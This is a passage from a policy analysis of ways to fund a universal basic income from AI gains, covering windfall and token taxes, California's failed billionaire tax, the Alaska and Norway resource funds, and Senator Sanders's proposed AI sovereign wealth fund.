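Governments moved quickly by using tax offices that already knew the companies. Faivre and Cen argue that AI taxes could also be introduced quickly, since companies already file returns and governments already audit them. They add that the US Congress can pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

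Counting from the date a government announces a tax makes the process look faster than it is, because the profits appear earlier. Britain announced its wartime duty 13 months after the First World War began, though it backdated the charge to the start of the war. The Labour Party had promised the utilities tax for years in opposition and designed it before winning the 1997 election. Some of the companies it taxed had been privatised in the 1980s.

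Yields were much less reliable than dates. Despite its name, the US Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax was a tax on price. Producers paid a percentage of the difference between a barrel's selling price and a base price set by law. Forecasters assumed that oil prices would keep rising, but they fell, and after they collapsed in 1986 there was almost nothing left to tax, so Congress repealed the law in 1988. Producers could also deduct the tax from their taxable income, and the Congressional Research Service put the government's net gain at only about $40 billion. A forecast of token-tax revenue could be wrong for the same reason, because the price of a token has been falling fast.

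Britain's 2022 energy levy charged oil and gas companies an extra 25% on profits but let them deduct more than the full cost of new investments. That October, Shell said it had not yet owed any of the levy because it had invested so heavily in the North Sea. AI companies are investing on a far larger scale, so a profits tax with a similar deduction could raise nothing from them for years.

The utilities tax hit its target because it was based on past profits, which companies could no longer change or move abroad. The government valued each privatised company at nine times its average annual profit over roughly the first four years after its sale, subtracted the sale price, and taxed the difference at 23%. A tax on the rise in AI companies' value up to some earlier date could work in the same way, but only once, and a UBI needs money every month.

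Italy's bank tax shows how quickly a government can weaken a levy after announcing it. In August 2023 ministers said they would take 40% of the extra interest income that banks were earning as rates rose. Bank shares fell sharply the next day, and within a day the finance ministry capped the tax at 0.1% of a bank's assets. Parliament then let banks put two and a half times the amount into their own reserves instead of paying, and nearly all of them did.

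None of the peacetime taxes raised as much as 1% of GDP in any year. The wartime taxes, with top rates of 80% in Britain and 95% in the United States, raised about 5% of GDP, or half the cost of a $12,000 UBI. That was during total war, when governments urgently needed to buy almost everything companies could make.

### War and the case for taxing the rich

*Taxing the Rich* (2016), by the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage, uses income and inheritance tax rates from twenty countries over two centuries to examine why governments have imposed very high taxes on the wealthy. Mass mobilisation for war led to higher taxes on the rich, while rising inequality and the spread of the vote did not reliably do so. Countries that drafted millions of men for the First World War raised their top rates much further than countries that stayed out.

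Their explanation is fairness. The state was forcing ordinary men to fight while owners of capital stayed home and often profited from the war, so heavy taxes on the rich could be justified as compensation for the state's unequal treatment. Campaigners called for the "conscription of wealth". Once wars no longer needed mass armies, the argument was no longer persuasive and top rates came down.

A compensatory argument could draw on several claims that the state, or AI companies with the state's permission, has favoured owners at other people's expense. Ramzanali writes that five technology companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and that today's AI rests on decades of public research spending. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of one token-tax bill, stresses that AI companies trained their systems on human work. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov,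 2026) quotes Bill Gates's complaint that the tax system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines".

However, the parallel with the military draft is weak in the most important respects. No government orders people to give up their jobs to AI, and the losses would not fall on nearly every family at once, as a draft did. Owners can also reply that they risked their own money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that "extreme levels of inequality" would justify "a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds", but in Scheve and Stasavage's history, arguments from inequality seldom persuaded governments to tax the rich more heavily.

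A closer precedent may be Britain in 1997. Labour argued that the state had sold the utilities too cheaply and that the public was owed the difference. Even without a war, that argument was enough to support a one-off tax worth about 0.6% of GDP. A complaint that AI companies got public research, tax breaks and other people's writing for too little could plausibly support a similar tax. The complaint would have to become much stronger to support permanent taxes of 10% of GDP, perhaps through a wave of layoffs that voters blamed on government policy.

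### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, voters in California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, rejected Proposition 40, the largest American test of a wealth tax so far. It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. The tax would have covered most of their assets, including their stakes in companies (Kaplow 2026, *California voters defeat billionaire tax proposal that divided Democrats*).

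The health workers' union behind the measure expected it to raise $100 billion, mostly for health care. That is a one-time sum of roughly $2,600 for each of about 39 million Californians. Even if the measure had passed, the first payments would have come in 2027, well over a year after the union filed it in October 2025.

Voters rejected California's wealth tax by 52.8% to 47.2%. Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat it, more than ten times what supporters spent (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*). The spending alone cannot explain the result, because Governor Gavin Newsom and other prominent Democrats also opposed the measure. In June the union offered to cut the rate to 2%. Newsom still argued that a wealth tax in one state would drive entrepreneurs out (Zaretsky, *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes*).

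It is hard to say whether billionaires would have left. The measure applied to those living in California on 1 January 2026, ten months before the vote, so any who left later would still have owed the tax. News outlets reported that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had moved several of their companies out of the state around the deadline. Moving companies' registrations is much easier than moving a workforce, and nobody has published a full count of who left. The bigger danger for the state budget was losing departing billionaires' income tax in later years.

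Research on earlier taxes gives a mixed answer:

- Cristobal Young and colleagues used the tax returns of every American earning over $1 million from 1999 to 2011. About 2.4% of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9% of the general population.
- Joshua Rauh and Ryan Shyu studied California's 2012 increase in its top income tax rates. Departures by top earners rose by about 0.8 percentage points, and moves and lower reported income together wiped out about 45% of the expected extra revenue in the first year.
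- Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson followed the 400 richest Americans after a change in federal law made state estate taxes more costly. By 2010 about a fifth of those who had lived in states with an estate tax had moved to states without one, and hardly any had moved the other way. Most states would still have raised more from the tax than they lost.

Ordinary millionaires mostly stay put because of their jobs and families, while the very richest, including the owners of AI companies, are more mobile. A state that taxes them could still gain revenue overall, but it should expect to collect much less than a calculation based on today's residents suggests.

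The same voters approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business holdings and intellectual property. Billionaires contributed $159 million to support it, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). Only another ballot measure can undo it. The union plans to try again in 2028, but its failed wealth tax proposal has left California less able to tax AI fortunes than before.

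Taxing high incomes was more popular. Californians also indefinitely extended a higher tax rate on incomes above $371,000, one of five tax questions that LAist's *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) counted on the ballot. Washington state voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado adopted higher rates for higher earners, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Such taxes reach the salaries of AI engineers and the gains of shareholders who sell, but they miss founders who keep their shares, and those founders would own much of the new wealth.

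### Token-tax bills in Congress

Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), the leading token-tax bill in the U.S. Congress, on 6 August. It was referred to two committees. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. Casar said in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog that taxing the higher of the two would stop companies from avoiding the tax by redefining a token.

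According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, a company that used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, to cut its workforce costs would owe the tax itself. This would close one gap in the tax but lead to disputes over what a company intended to use its software for.

The starting rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5%, and the rates increase automatically as unemployment rises above that. The starting rates would raise little. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year at their latest quarterly rates, and 3% of that is $3.2 billion, or one thousandth of the cost of a $12,000 UBI. A 10% token tax, which the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo has said his firm would be willing to pay, would raise about $11 billion from the two companies. The bill would spend the money on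 public jobs in areas such as housing, child care and elder care, not on cash for everyone.

Senator Kelly's bill, which he introduced on 24 September, would tax AI use, digital advertising and AI companies' excess profits. The Treasury would first provide $30 billion, which the taxes would repay over time, so workers would not have to wait for AI companies to become profitable. The money would pay for training and small-business programmes and raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026), the bill had no co-sponsors.

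Voters seem more open to taxing AI than Congress is. Ramzanali cites a poll for the group Project 270 in which 64% of voters in battleground states backed new taxes on AI and large technology companies. But voters in California could support taxing the rich in general and still reject a specific wealth tax. Republicans have been more cautious. Senator Mike Rounds, who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, told Roll Call in *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) that a tax would slow American development and send it elsewhere. If Congress doesn't pass the token tax bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

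## How resource wealth funds were set up and what they paid

Some governments share oil or mineral income through a sovereign wealth fund. People who want to share the gains from AI often cite Alaska, which has sent its residents a yearly payment since 1982, and Norway, which owns the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. Both governments already owned the resource, and setting up their funds still took many years.

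| Step | Alaska | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of oil | 1968 | 1969 |
| Vote or law creating the fund | 1976, 8 years after the discovery | 1990, 21 years after the discovery |
| First deposit | 1977 | 1996 |
| Rule for spending the returns | 1980, replaced in 1982 | 2001 |
| First payment to citizens | 1982, 14 years after the discovery | None |
| Recent value | $89 billion | Roughly $2 trillion |

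### How Alaska spent its first windfall

In 1969 Alaska auctioned drilling rights on its North Slope for $900 million. The state's budget that year was $124 million, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Legislators spent the money on buildings, student loans and other programmes, and it was gone before the first oil entered the pipeline in 1977. Cole's *The Permanent Fund at 50* recounts that John Huber, a state senator, said his constituents wanted a savings plan because the state had "piddled away" the $900 million.

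Alaska's constitution did not allow legislators to reserve revenue for a particular purpose, so creating a savings fund required an amendment. Voters approved one in November 1976 by 75,588 to 38,518. It puts at least 25% of the state's royalties and some other mineral income into the Alaska Permanent Fund. Legislators can spend the fund's investment income, but they cannot spend the principal (the money paid in) without another public vote.

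The Alaska Permanent Fund received its first deposit, only $734,000, in February 1977. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations* describes four years of public argument over whether the money should go into ordinary investments or into a bank for local development. In 1980 the legislature chose investments, created a corporation to manage them, and passed a law to pay residents a dividend.

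### The first formula in court

The 1980 law gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. A resident since 1959 would have received $1,050, and a newcomer $50. Ron and Patricia Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued, and the US Supreme Court froze the payments while the case went on.

Alaska's lawyers defended the unequal shares partly as a way to protect the fund. They argued that if everyone received the same amount, residents would expect future arrivals to dilute their share and would press legislators to pay out as much as possible straight away. The U.S. Supreme Court found that this could not justify rewarding people for years they had already spent in the state, and on 14 June 1982 it struck the law down as a violation of equal protection.

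The legislature had already prepared a replacement that paid everyone with six months' residence the same amount. Governor Jay Hammond signed it on 16 June, and about 1,000 cheques were ready to post shortly after midnight, according to Cole's *Dunleavy history lesson goes wrong on 'Dividend Appreciation Day'*. That year, 470,897 people received $1,000 each. The final step took hours because the money, the law and the lists of applicants were all ready. Deciding what the fund was for and who should share in it had taken the previous five and a half years.

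### The dividend formula and what Alaskans receive

Two laws set the formula. The income rule, as printed in Justia's *2018 Alaska Statutes* (2018), makes 21% of the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years available for distribution. The Alaska Legislature's *An Act Providing for permanent fund dividends* (1982) sends half of the distributable income to residents in equal shares:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (net income over five years) ÷ (number of eligible people)

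Residents get half of 21% of the fund's net income over five years, which is 52.5% of an average year's net income. Net income leaves out gains on investments the fund still holds, and using a five-year total reduces the effect of unusually good or bad years in the markets.

The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* records $31.3 billion in payments from 1982 to 2024. The yearly payment per person ranged from $331 in 1984 to $3,284 in 2022. About 624,000 people, or 84% of the population, received the 2024 payment.

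Alaska followed the formula until 2016, when Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's dividend money. Oil prices had collapsed, and the state had repealed its personal income tax in 1980. The payment fell from $2,072 to $1,022. A serving state senator and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. According to the Alaska Department of Law, the court held that spending the fund's income is subject to the normal budget process, including the governor's veto. The formula is still in state law, but legislators do not have to follow it.

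They have not followed the formula since. In 2017 residents received $1,100 when the formula would have paid more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The 2025 payment of $1,000 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). In 2026 Governor Mike Dunleavy asked for the full formula amount, about $3,650 each. The House cut his $2.37 billion request to $992 million and the Senate cut it further to $674 million, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026). With a $200 supplement for energy costs, residents received $1,200, about a third of the formula amount.

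The state paid less than the formula dividend because schools, roads and health care need the same money. Another rule, in FindLaw's *Alaska Statutes Title 37. Public Finance § 37.13.140. Income* (2025), limits legislators' annual draw from the fund to 5% of its average market value, which now allows roughly $4 billion. That draw pays for 50% to 60% of state operations, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), and the full formula dividend would have taken well over half of it. Cutting the dividend took $2,450 from every recipient, rich or poor, so it cost poor households a much larger share of their income than an income tax would have.

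Even a state that gave its whole annual draw to residents would struggle to pay a basic income. Alaska's fund holds about $143,000 for each recipient, after almost fifty years of saving in a state with a lot of oil and few people. A 5 per cent draw on that is about $7,100 a year. To pay every American adult $12,000 a year at the same rate, a national fund would need about $65 trillion, twice the country's annual GDP.

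### The dividend and work

Economists disagree about whether regular cash payments make people work less. Alaska's dividend is useful evidence because it is permanent and goes to nearly everyone, but that also leaves almost no Alaskans without it to serve as a comparison group. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) instead estimates what would have happened without the dividend by using a weighted average of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington. This "synthetic Alaska" resembled the real one in employment, age, education and industry before the first payment.

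From 1982 to 2014, the share of Alaskans with jobs averaged 0.1 percentage points higher than in synthetic Alaska. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0 points lower to 3.3 points higher, so the true effect could be a loss of up to about one job in twenty. The share of people working part-time was 1.8 points higher, an increase of 17%, and married women accounted for much of it. To check whether the method tends to produce false effects, Jones and Marinescu repeated it 1,836 times for other states and other starting years. For employment, about 94% of these runs gave a larger difference than the one for Alaska.

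They suggest that two effects offset each other. Earlier research on lottery winners implies that the extra income alone should have reduced employment by about 1.7 points, while residents' spending should have added about 1.0 point by creating jobs, mostly in local shops and services. Their result is consistent with that explanation, but its confidence interval also includes the lottery estimate alone.

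The average family received about $3,900 a year, and few people could give up a job for that. A payment large enough to live on might lead more people to quit. If AI already did most jobs, it would matter much less whether the payment discouraged work. Extra spending would also create fewer jobs, because shops could meet the demand with machines.

### Norway's slower route

Oil companies found the large Ekofisk field in the Norwegian North Sea in late 1969, and production began in 1971. For the next two decades the state spent its oil income as it arrived. In 1990 parliament passed a law creating an oil fund, but the law allowed deposits only from oil money left after covering the rest of the budget's deficit. Norway was in a recession and a banking crisis, and nothing was left over until 1996. The first deposit was about 2 billion kroner, or roughly $300 million.

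In 2001 Norway's government adopted a rule that it may spend, on average over time, only the fund's expected return after inflation. It put that return at 4% a year and lowered the figure to 3% in 2017. It can spend more in a recession and less in a boom. The money goes into the national budget, where it pays for about a quarter of government spending, and citizens receive no direct payments. The fund invests only abroad, because spending so much oil money at home would have pushed up prices and wages and hurt other exporters.

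Withdrawing 3% a year from Norway's $2 trillion fund provides about $60 billion. Shared equally among the country's 5.6 million residents, that would be less than $11,000 each, and the government would lose a quarter of its budget. The most successful fund in the world could therefore almost pay for a basic income of the size American advocates propose, if Norwegians gave up everything else it pays for.

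Norway also shows that a country can receive some AI profits without passing any AI law. Its fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including stakes in Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, so its value rises when their share prices rise.

### Faster payments and failed funds

Iran paid far more people far more quickly. The state had been selling fuel, electricity and bread well below cost. In January 2010 parliament passed a law to raise those prices and return much of the money in cash, and on 19 December 2010 people could withdraw their first payments. More than 60 million people received about $45 a month each, and the median household's payments came to 29% of its income. The government had opened bank accounts and made deposits before it raised prices, so that families could see the compensation first. Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei studied household surveys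 from before and after the reform and found no sign that it reduced work overall.

The law did not tie the payment to prices, so it stayed at 455,000 rials a month, and inflation cut its value by more than half within five years. Raising the subsidized prices also brought in less than the payments cost, and the government had to find the rest elsewhere. Iran's eleven months from law to cash are still a useful benchmark, because the country had far more people than Alaska and the payments were big enough to matter. The program converted a subsidy that the state already controlled, so nobody had to hand over an asset first.

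Mongolia started paying its citizens before it had enough mining income to cover the payments. In the 2008 election, both main parties promised every citizen a large sum from the country's mines, most of which were not yet producing. Parliament created a fund in November 2009, payments began in 2010, and by 2011 each citizen was receiving 21,000 tugrik a month, about $17. The government funded the payments partly with advances and loans against future mining income, and it ended the universal payment in 2012.

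Timor-Leste set up its petroleum fund in 2005, three years after independence, and made the first deposit the same year. The fund holds around $18 billion and pays for most of the state budget, but it pays no general dividend. The law sets a sustainable withdrawal of 3% of the country's petroleum wealth, but governments may ask parliament for more and have done so in most years. The country's main gas field stopped producing in 2025, and officials project that the fund will run out in the 2030s.

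Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, once had one of the world's highest incomes per person from phosphate mining. Its royalties trust fell from about A$1.3 billion in 1991 to A$138 million in 2002. Bad property investments, borrowing against the trust and an expensive, unsuccessful London musical all contributed to the loss. The United States financed the trust fund for the Marshall Islands' basic income under a treaty, partly as compensation for nuclear tests, so the country did not have to save for it.

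### Which conditions hold for AI

Alaska and Norway owned their oil before anybody knew how much it was worth. Alaska chose the land around Prudhoe Bay in 1964 as part of its statehood entitlement, and Norway claimed its seabed in 1963. Companies accepted the state's terms before they drilled, and an oil field cannot move abroad. No government is in that position with AI, because private investors already own the companies and value them at trillions of dollars. A state would have to buy a share, tax the companies or take a share, as Senator Sanders proposes to do with half of the leading companies' shares. A Hoover Institution essay adds that AI is not a natural resource and that its value depends on private firms continuing to innovate, which they may do less if they expect to lose ownership. Governments do own some of what AI companies need, including land and rights to connect to the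 grid, but companies can usually find another site.

Oil is also easy to measure. All North Slope oil leaves through a single pipeline, and buyers around the world quote a price per barrel. Even so, Alaska sued oil companies in 1977 over the value they put on its royalty oil, and the settlements took until the 1990s. A fixed number of shares is much easier to count than AI tokens, so in this respect public ownership would suit AI better than a tax on its use.

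Alaska and Norway received revenue years before they promised anyone a share of the returns. By contrast, a fund holding shares in today's loss-making AI companies could wait years for its first dividend. Alaska collected $900 million eight years before its pipeline opened because bidders paid for rights that only the state could sell, and the permit auctions that the AI Futures Project proposes could raise money from AI early in the same way. Mongolia borrowed against expected revenue, and a government that borrowed against expected AI profits would be repeating that mistake.

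Once payments start, recipients defend them, and recipients of an AI dividend would probably do the same. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40% of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives. No Alaskan government has abolished it in 44 years, and since 2022 legislators have approved larger payments in election years than in the years between. But recipients could not prevent the cuts after 2016, when the dividend was competing with schools and health care for the same money. An AI dividend would face the same competition if wage taxes shrank, and no recipients would defend it until the first payment arrived.

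## Public shares in AI companies

Alaska and Norway owned their oil, but a government that wants part of an AI company has to get it from private owners. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders proposes to make AI companies pay a tax in shares, and OpenAI has discussed giving some shares away. Under a 2025 tax law, the Treasury pays for small stock-market investments for newborns.

### How the Sanders bill would work

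In a Senate speech on 1 June 2026, Sanders proposed taxing the stock of the largest AI companies, which he called "far more valuable" than their profits, as Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. An early account in Fortune described the plan as a public stake in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June, is much broader, covering any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI services, AI data centres, computing equipment for AI, or advanced robotics. "AI services" means developing or selling a model whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nvidia, makers of memory chips and owners of large data centres would therefore be covered alongside the AI labs.

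The wide coverage suits a long-run fund. In the full-automation case of Growiec and colleagues, nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of chips and robots, so a fund that held only software companies would receive little of it.

Each company would pay the tax in new shares, enough to give the Treasury half of its stock. The American Action Forum points out that a company could not use existing shares. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100, so its owners would keep all their shares but their stake would halve. Even a company that makes losses could pay the tax without spending cash.

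Sanders calls the tax one-time, but whenever a company issued more shares, to investors or as pay for employees, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury. That would amount to a charge on raising money. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If the Treasury already owned half of OpenAI, its stake would gain $15 billion from that sale, and the other existing owners would lose $15 billion. That is about 2% of their $700 billion, but AI companies raise money often, so the losses would add up.

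The bill also includes rules to stop companies from escaping the tax. A company that moved its headquarters abroad would still owe the tax if its old shareholders kept more than half of it, or if its managers and a large part of its business stayed in the United States. A company that underpaid would owe enough shares to bring the Treasury's stake to 60%.

The tax would take effect 90 days after the bill became law. Companies that mix AI with other business would have the same 90 days to split in two, and the Treasury would take half of the AI part only. The two parts could not share directors or own each other's shares. For Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta this would be a huge task. The US government's breakup of the telephone company AT&T in the 1980s took about two years after the settlement.

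A rushed split could also let companies move profits out of the fund's reach. Before separating, Microsoft could sign a long contract for its AI business to rent AI to its office-software business at very low prices. The profit would then go to the software company, in which the public would own no shares. The Treasury could write rules against such contracts, but would have less than three months to do it.

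### Who would vote the shares

A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund. The president would nominate its seven members from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would have to approve them. Members would serve five-year terms, and no more than four could belong to the same party. They could not own shares in AI companies, or work for one within five years of leaving the commission.

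The commission would vote the public's shares and place representatives on company boards. Companies would have to issue new shares in proportion to each existing class, so the commission would also get half of any shares that give founders extra votes. With exactly half the votes, it could block any proposal that needed a majority but could not pass one by itself.

The bill's five goals for the commission are worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The commission's board representatives could pursue them "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests" of the company, and shareholders could not sue them for it. Sanders told reporters that commissioners could work to stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

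That power could reduce the money available for redistribution. If the commission stopped a company from selling software that replaced office workers, those workers would keep their wages and the fund would receive smaller dividends. Sanders could reasonably regard that as a success, because wages reach people without any government scheme. But the fund depends on profits from the automation that the commission could hold back, and the bill does not rank the commission's goals.

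### What the fund could pay

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, estimated the fund's value at June 2026 share prices and proposed to pay out 5% a year:

0.05 × $7 trillion = $350 billion

$350 billion ÷ 342 million people ≈ $1,020 each

The payment would be $1,000 a year, although the headline of Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) gives it as a monthly amount. The payments would cover about 11% of the cost of a $12,000 UBI. Funding the whole UBI would take a $65 trillion fund. Because the public would own only half of each company, the companies would have to be worth about $130 trillion, roughly nine times the $14 trillion that Sanders's estimate implies.

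Even paying the $1,020 would require further laws, because the bill only authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund each year. Legislators would still have to vote for the money annually, and they could spend it on health care, education or housing instead of cash payments. Alaska's legislators faced the same choice after 2016 and cut the dividend.

The bill also bars any payout that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, although he acknowledged that many AI companies do not make a profit. Large American companies typically pay annual dividends of a little over 1% of their market value. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $205 a person.

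Higher dividends could not easily close the gap. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon together make about $520 billion a year in profit, on the figures used earlier. If they paid out all of it, leaving no earnings to buy equipment, and the fund covered their entire business, the public's half would be $260 billion, still $90 billion short. Other covered companies would add something, but OpenAI and Anthropic are losing money.

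Technology companies also tend to wait a long time before paying dividends. Microsoft went public in 1986 and paid its first dividend in 2003. Google went public in 2004 and paid its first in 2024. The commission could use its votes to press for earlier dividends. A fund that never sells its shares would have good reason to do so, because it would get no cash from share buybacks. But a young company that paid dividends would have less to spend on chips or would have to raise more money from investors.

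If the fund were allowed to sell shares, raising $350 billion a year would mean selling more than four times as much stock each year as Anthropic sold in its record public offering. Buyers would probably demand lower prices. The fund would also shrink unless its remaining shares gained at least 5% a year.

### When share prices fall

The bill bases each year's payout on the average of the fund's month-end values during that same fiscal year, so officials could not know the exact amount until the year ended. Alaska bases its annual draw on five years of values, which spreads the effect of a market fall over a longer period.

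The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). If the whole fund had followed that index and prices had then stayed level, the payout for the fiscal year that began on 1 October would have dropped from about $1,020 to under $800 a person. The recorded value of stakes in private companies would move less, since the Treasury might value them only once a year.

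Sanders's office replies that if values fall, the companies, not the federal government, bear the losses. That is true in the sense that the Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, but households that relied on the payment would lose part of it.

A better defence is that the shares work as insurance. If AI disappoints, the payments shrink, but people still have their wages. If AI replaces most workers, the companies that own the machines could become far more valuable, and the public would own half of them. The insurance works only if the gains go to companies in the fund. If competition passes the gains to customers as lower prices, or if landowners capture them, wages could fall without the fund growing enough to make up the loss.

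### OpenAI's offer and Trump's talks

OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a Public Wealth Fund to give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". The paper's proposals are not binding. On its web page for the paper, OpenAI calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine them.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* later reported that OpenAI had proposed donating between 1% and 5% of its shares to start such a fund, and had discussed the plan with White House officials for more than a year. By July, the Financial Times was reporting that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that the leading AI companies each give 5% (cited in Moon, 2026).

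On 5 June, President Trump also said the government might take shares in AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic was not taking part, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026), though it has separately proposed national funds with stakes in AI. The talks about OpenAI had not produced final terms, Chen reported in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026). Trump told reporters that under such a plan "the American public essentially becomes a partner". Later that month he said of the public that "it would make 'em rich" (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026).

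Public stakes of 5% would pay each person little. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion, 5% of OpenAI is worth $70 billion, and 5% of Anthropic is worth $75 billion at its November offer price. If it had the cash, a fund holding both stakes could pay out 5% of their value each year, which is $7.25 billion, or about $21 a person.

One practical advantage of a gift over a tax is that a company has little reason to sue over shares it agreed to give up. The US government has already acquired shares quickly by negotiation. In August 2025 it reached a deal within weeks to take about a tenth of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly from grants Intel had already won. But Intel had suspended its dividend the year before, so the stake gave the government no dividends to pass on to citizens.

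Trump also lacks a legal way to turn shares into payments. In February 2025 he signed an executive order calling for a sovereign wealth fund. Leddy quotes Tad DeHaven, of the libertarian Cato Institute, as writing that "no formal fund exists, and one cannot be created by executive order". Congress would have to create the fund and approve any payments from it.

### Investment accounts for children

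The closest thing the United States has to universal basic capital comes from the tax law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an investment account for each US citizen born between 2025 and 2028 whose parents sign up. Families can add up to $5,000 a year, and employers can contribute part of that. The money must go into low-cost funds that track an index of American shares, so children indirectly own small parts of Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

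The law allowed the first deposits from 4 July 2026, a year after it passed, which is quick for a new programme. But the oldest children in the scheme cannot withdraw anything until 2043, so the accounts could not help a parent who lost a job to AI in 2028.

The sums are also small. If shares gained 5% a year after inflation, $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years. A family that also added $5,000 every year would end up with about $143,000. Poor parents cannot afford such contributions, so the scheme could widen the wealth gap between children. With roughly 3.6 million births a year, the government's deposits total about $14 billion over four years, about a fifth of the value of a 5% stake in OpenAI.

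The accounts show that a government can put shares in citizens' names without taking over any company. Locking the money away until adulthood also postpones the risk that recipients will sell their stakes at once. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in June 2026 that "universal capital accounts" could support people if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. An account for every adult would need a much larger deposit and earlier access, and each change would make it more like a cash payment.

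### What anyone had agreed by December 2026

| Scheme | Public's assets | Yearly payout at 5% | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion at June prices | $350 billion, about $1,020 a person | In committee |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $145 billion | $7.25 billion, about $21 a person | No announced agreement |
| Children's accounts | About $14 billion in government deposits | Nothing until the children turn 18 | Law since July 2025 |

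Sanders's bill went to committee the day he introduced it, and BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no progress since. Like the token-tax bills, Sanders's bill will lapse in January 2027. No company appears to have transferred shares because of the summer's talks.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists commitments to internal controls on AI models, internal checks on those controls, outside audits, board oversight, and regular meetings to agree on safety standards. None of these commitments concerns taxes, shares or payments to the public. The accord mentions possible future laws only as a way to turn the safety measures into rules.

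The accord is also voluntary. Trump described it as morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Three months after he had talked of making the public a partner, the leaders of the companies he had named met with him at the White House, and the accord they signed did not mention sharing wealth.

### Challenges in court

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, unless it is a tax on income. California has about 11.5% of the population, so taxpayers there could owe only about that share of a direct tax, even though Californian companies hold a far larger share of AI wealth. That makes a direct tax on AI companies unworkable. An excise, which is a tax on an activity, only has to follow the same rules in every state.

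Sanders's bill calls its tax an excise on "systemically important AI activity". Supporters can cite *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on companies as an excise on doing business as a corporation. Opponents can reply that the charge looks like a property tax, because the amount owed depends on the company's value rather than on how much AI business it does. Two companies with identical AI sales could owe shares worth very different sums. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a tax on shareholders' part of companies' undistributed foreign profits, but it deliberately left open whether Congress can tax wealth.

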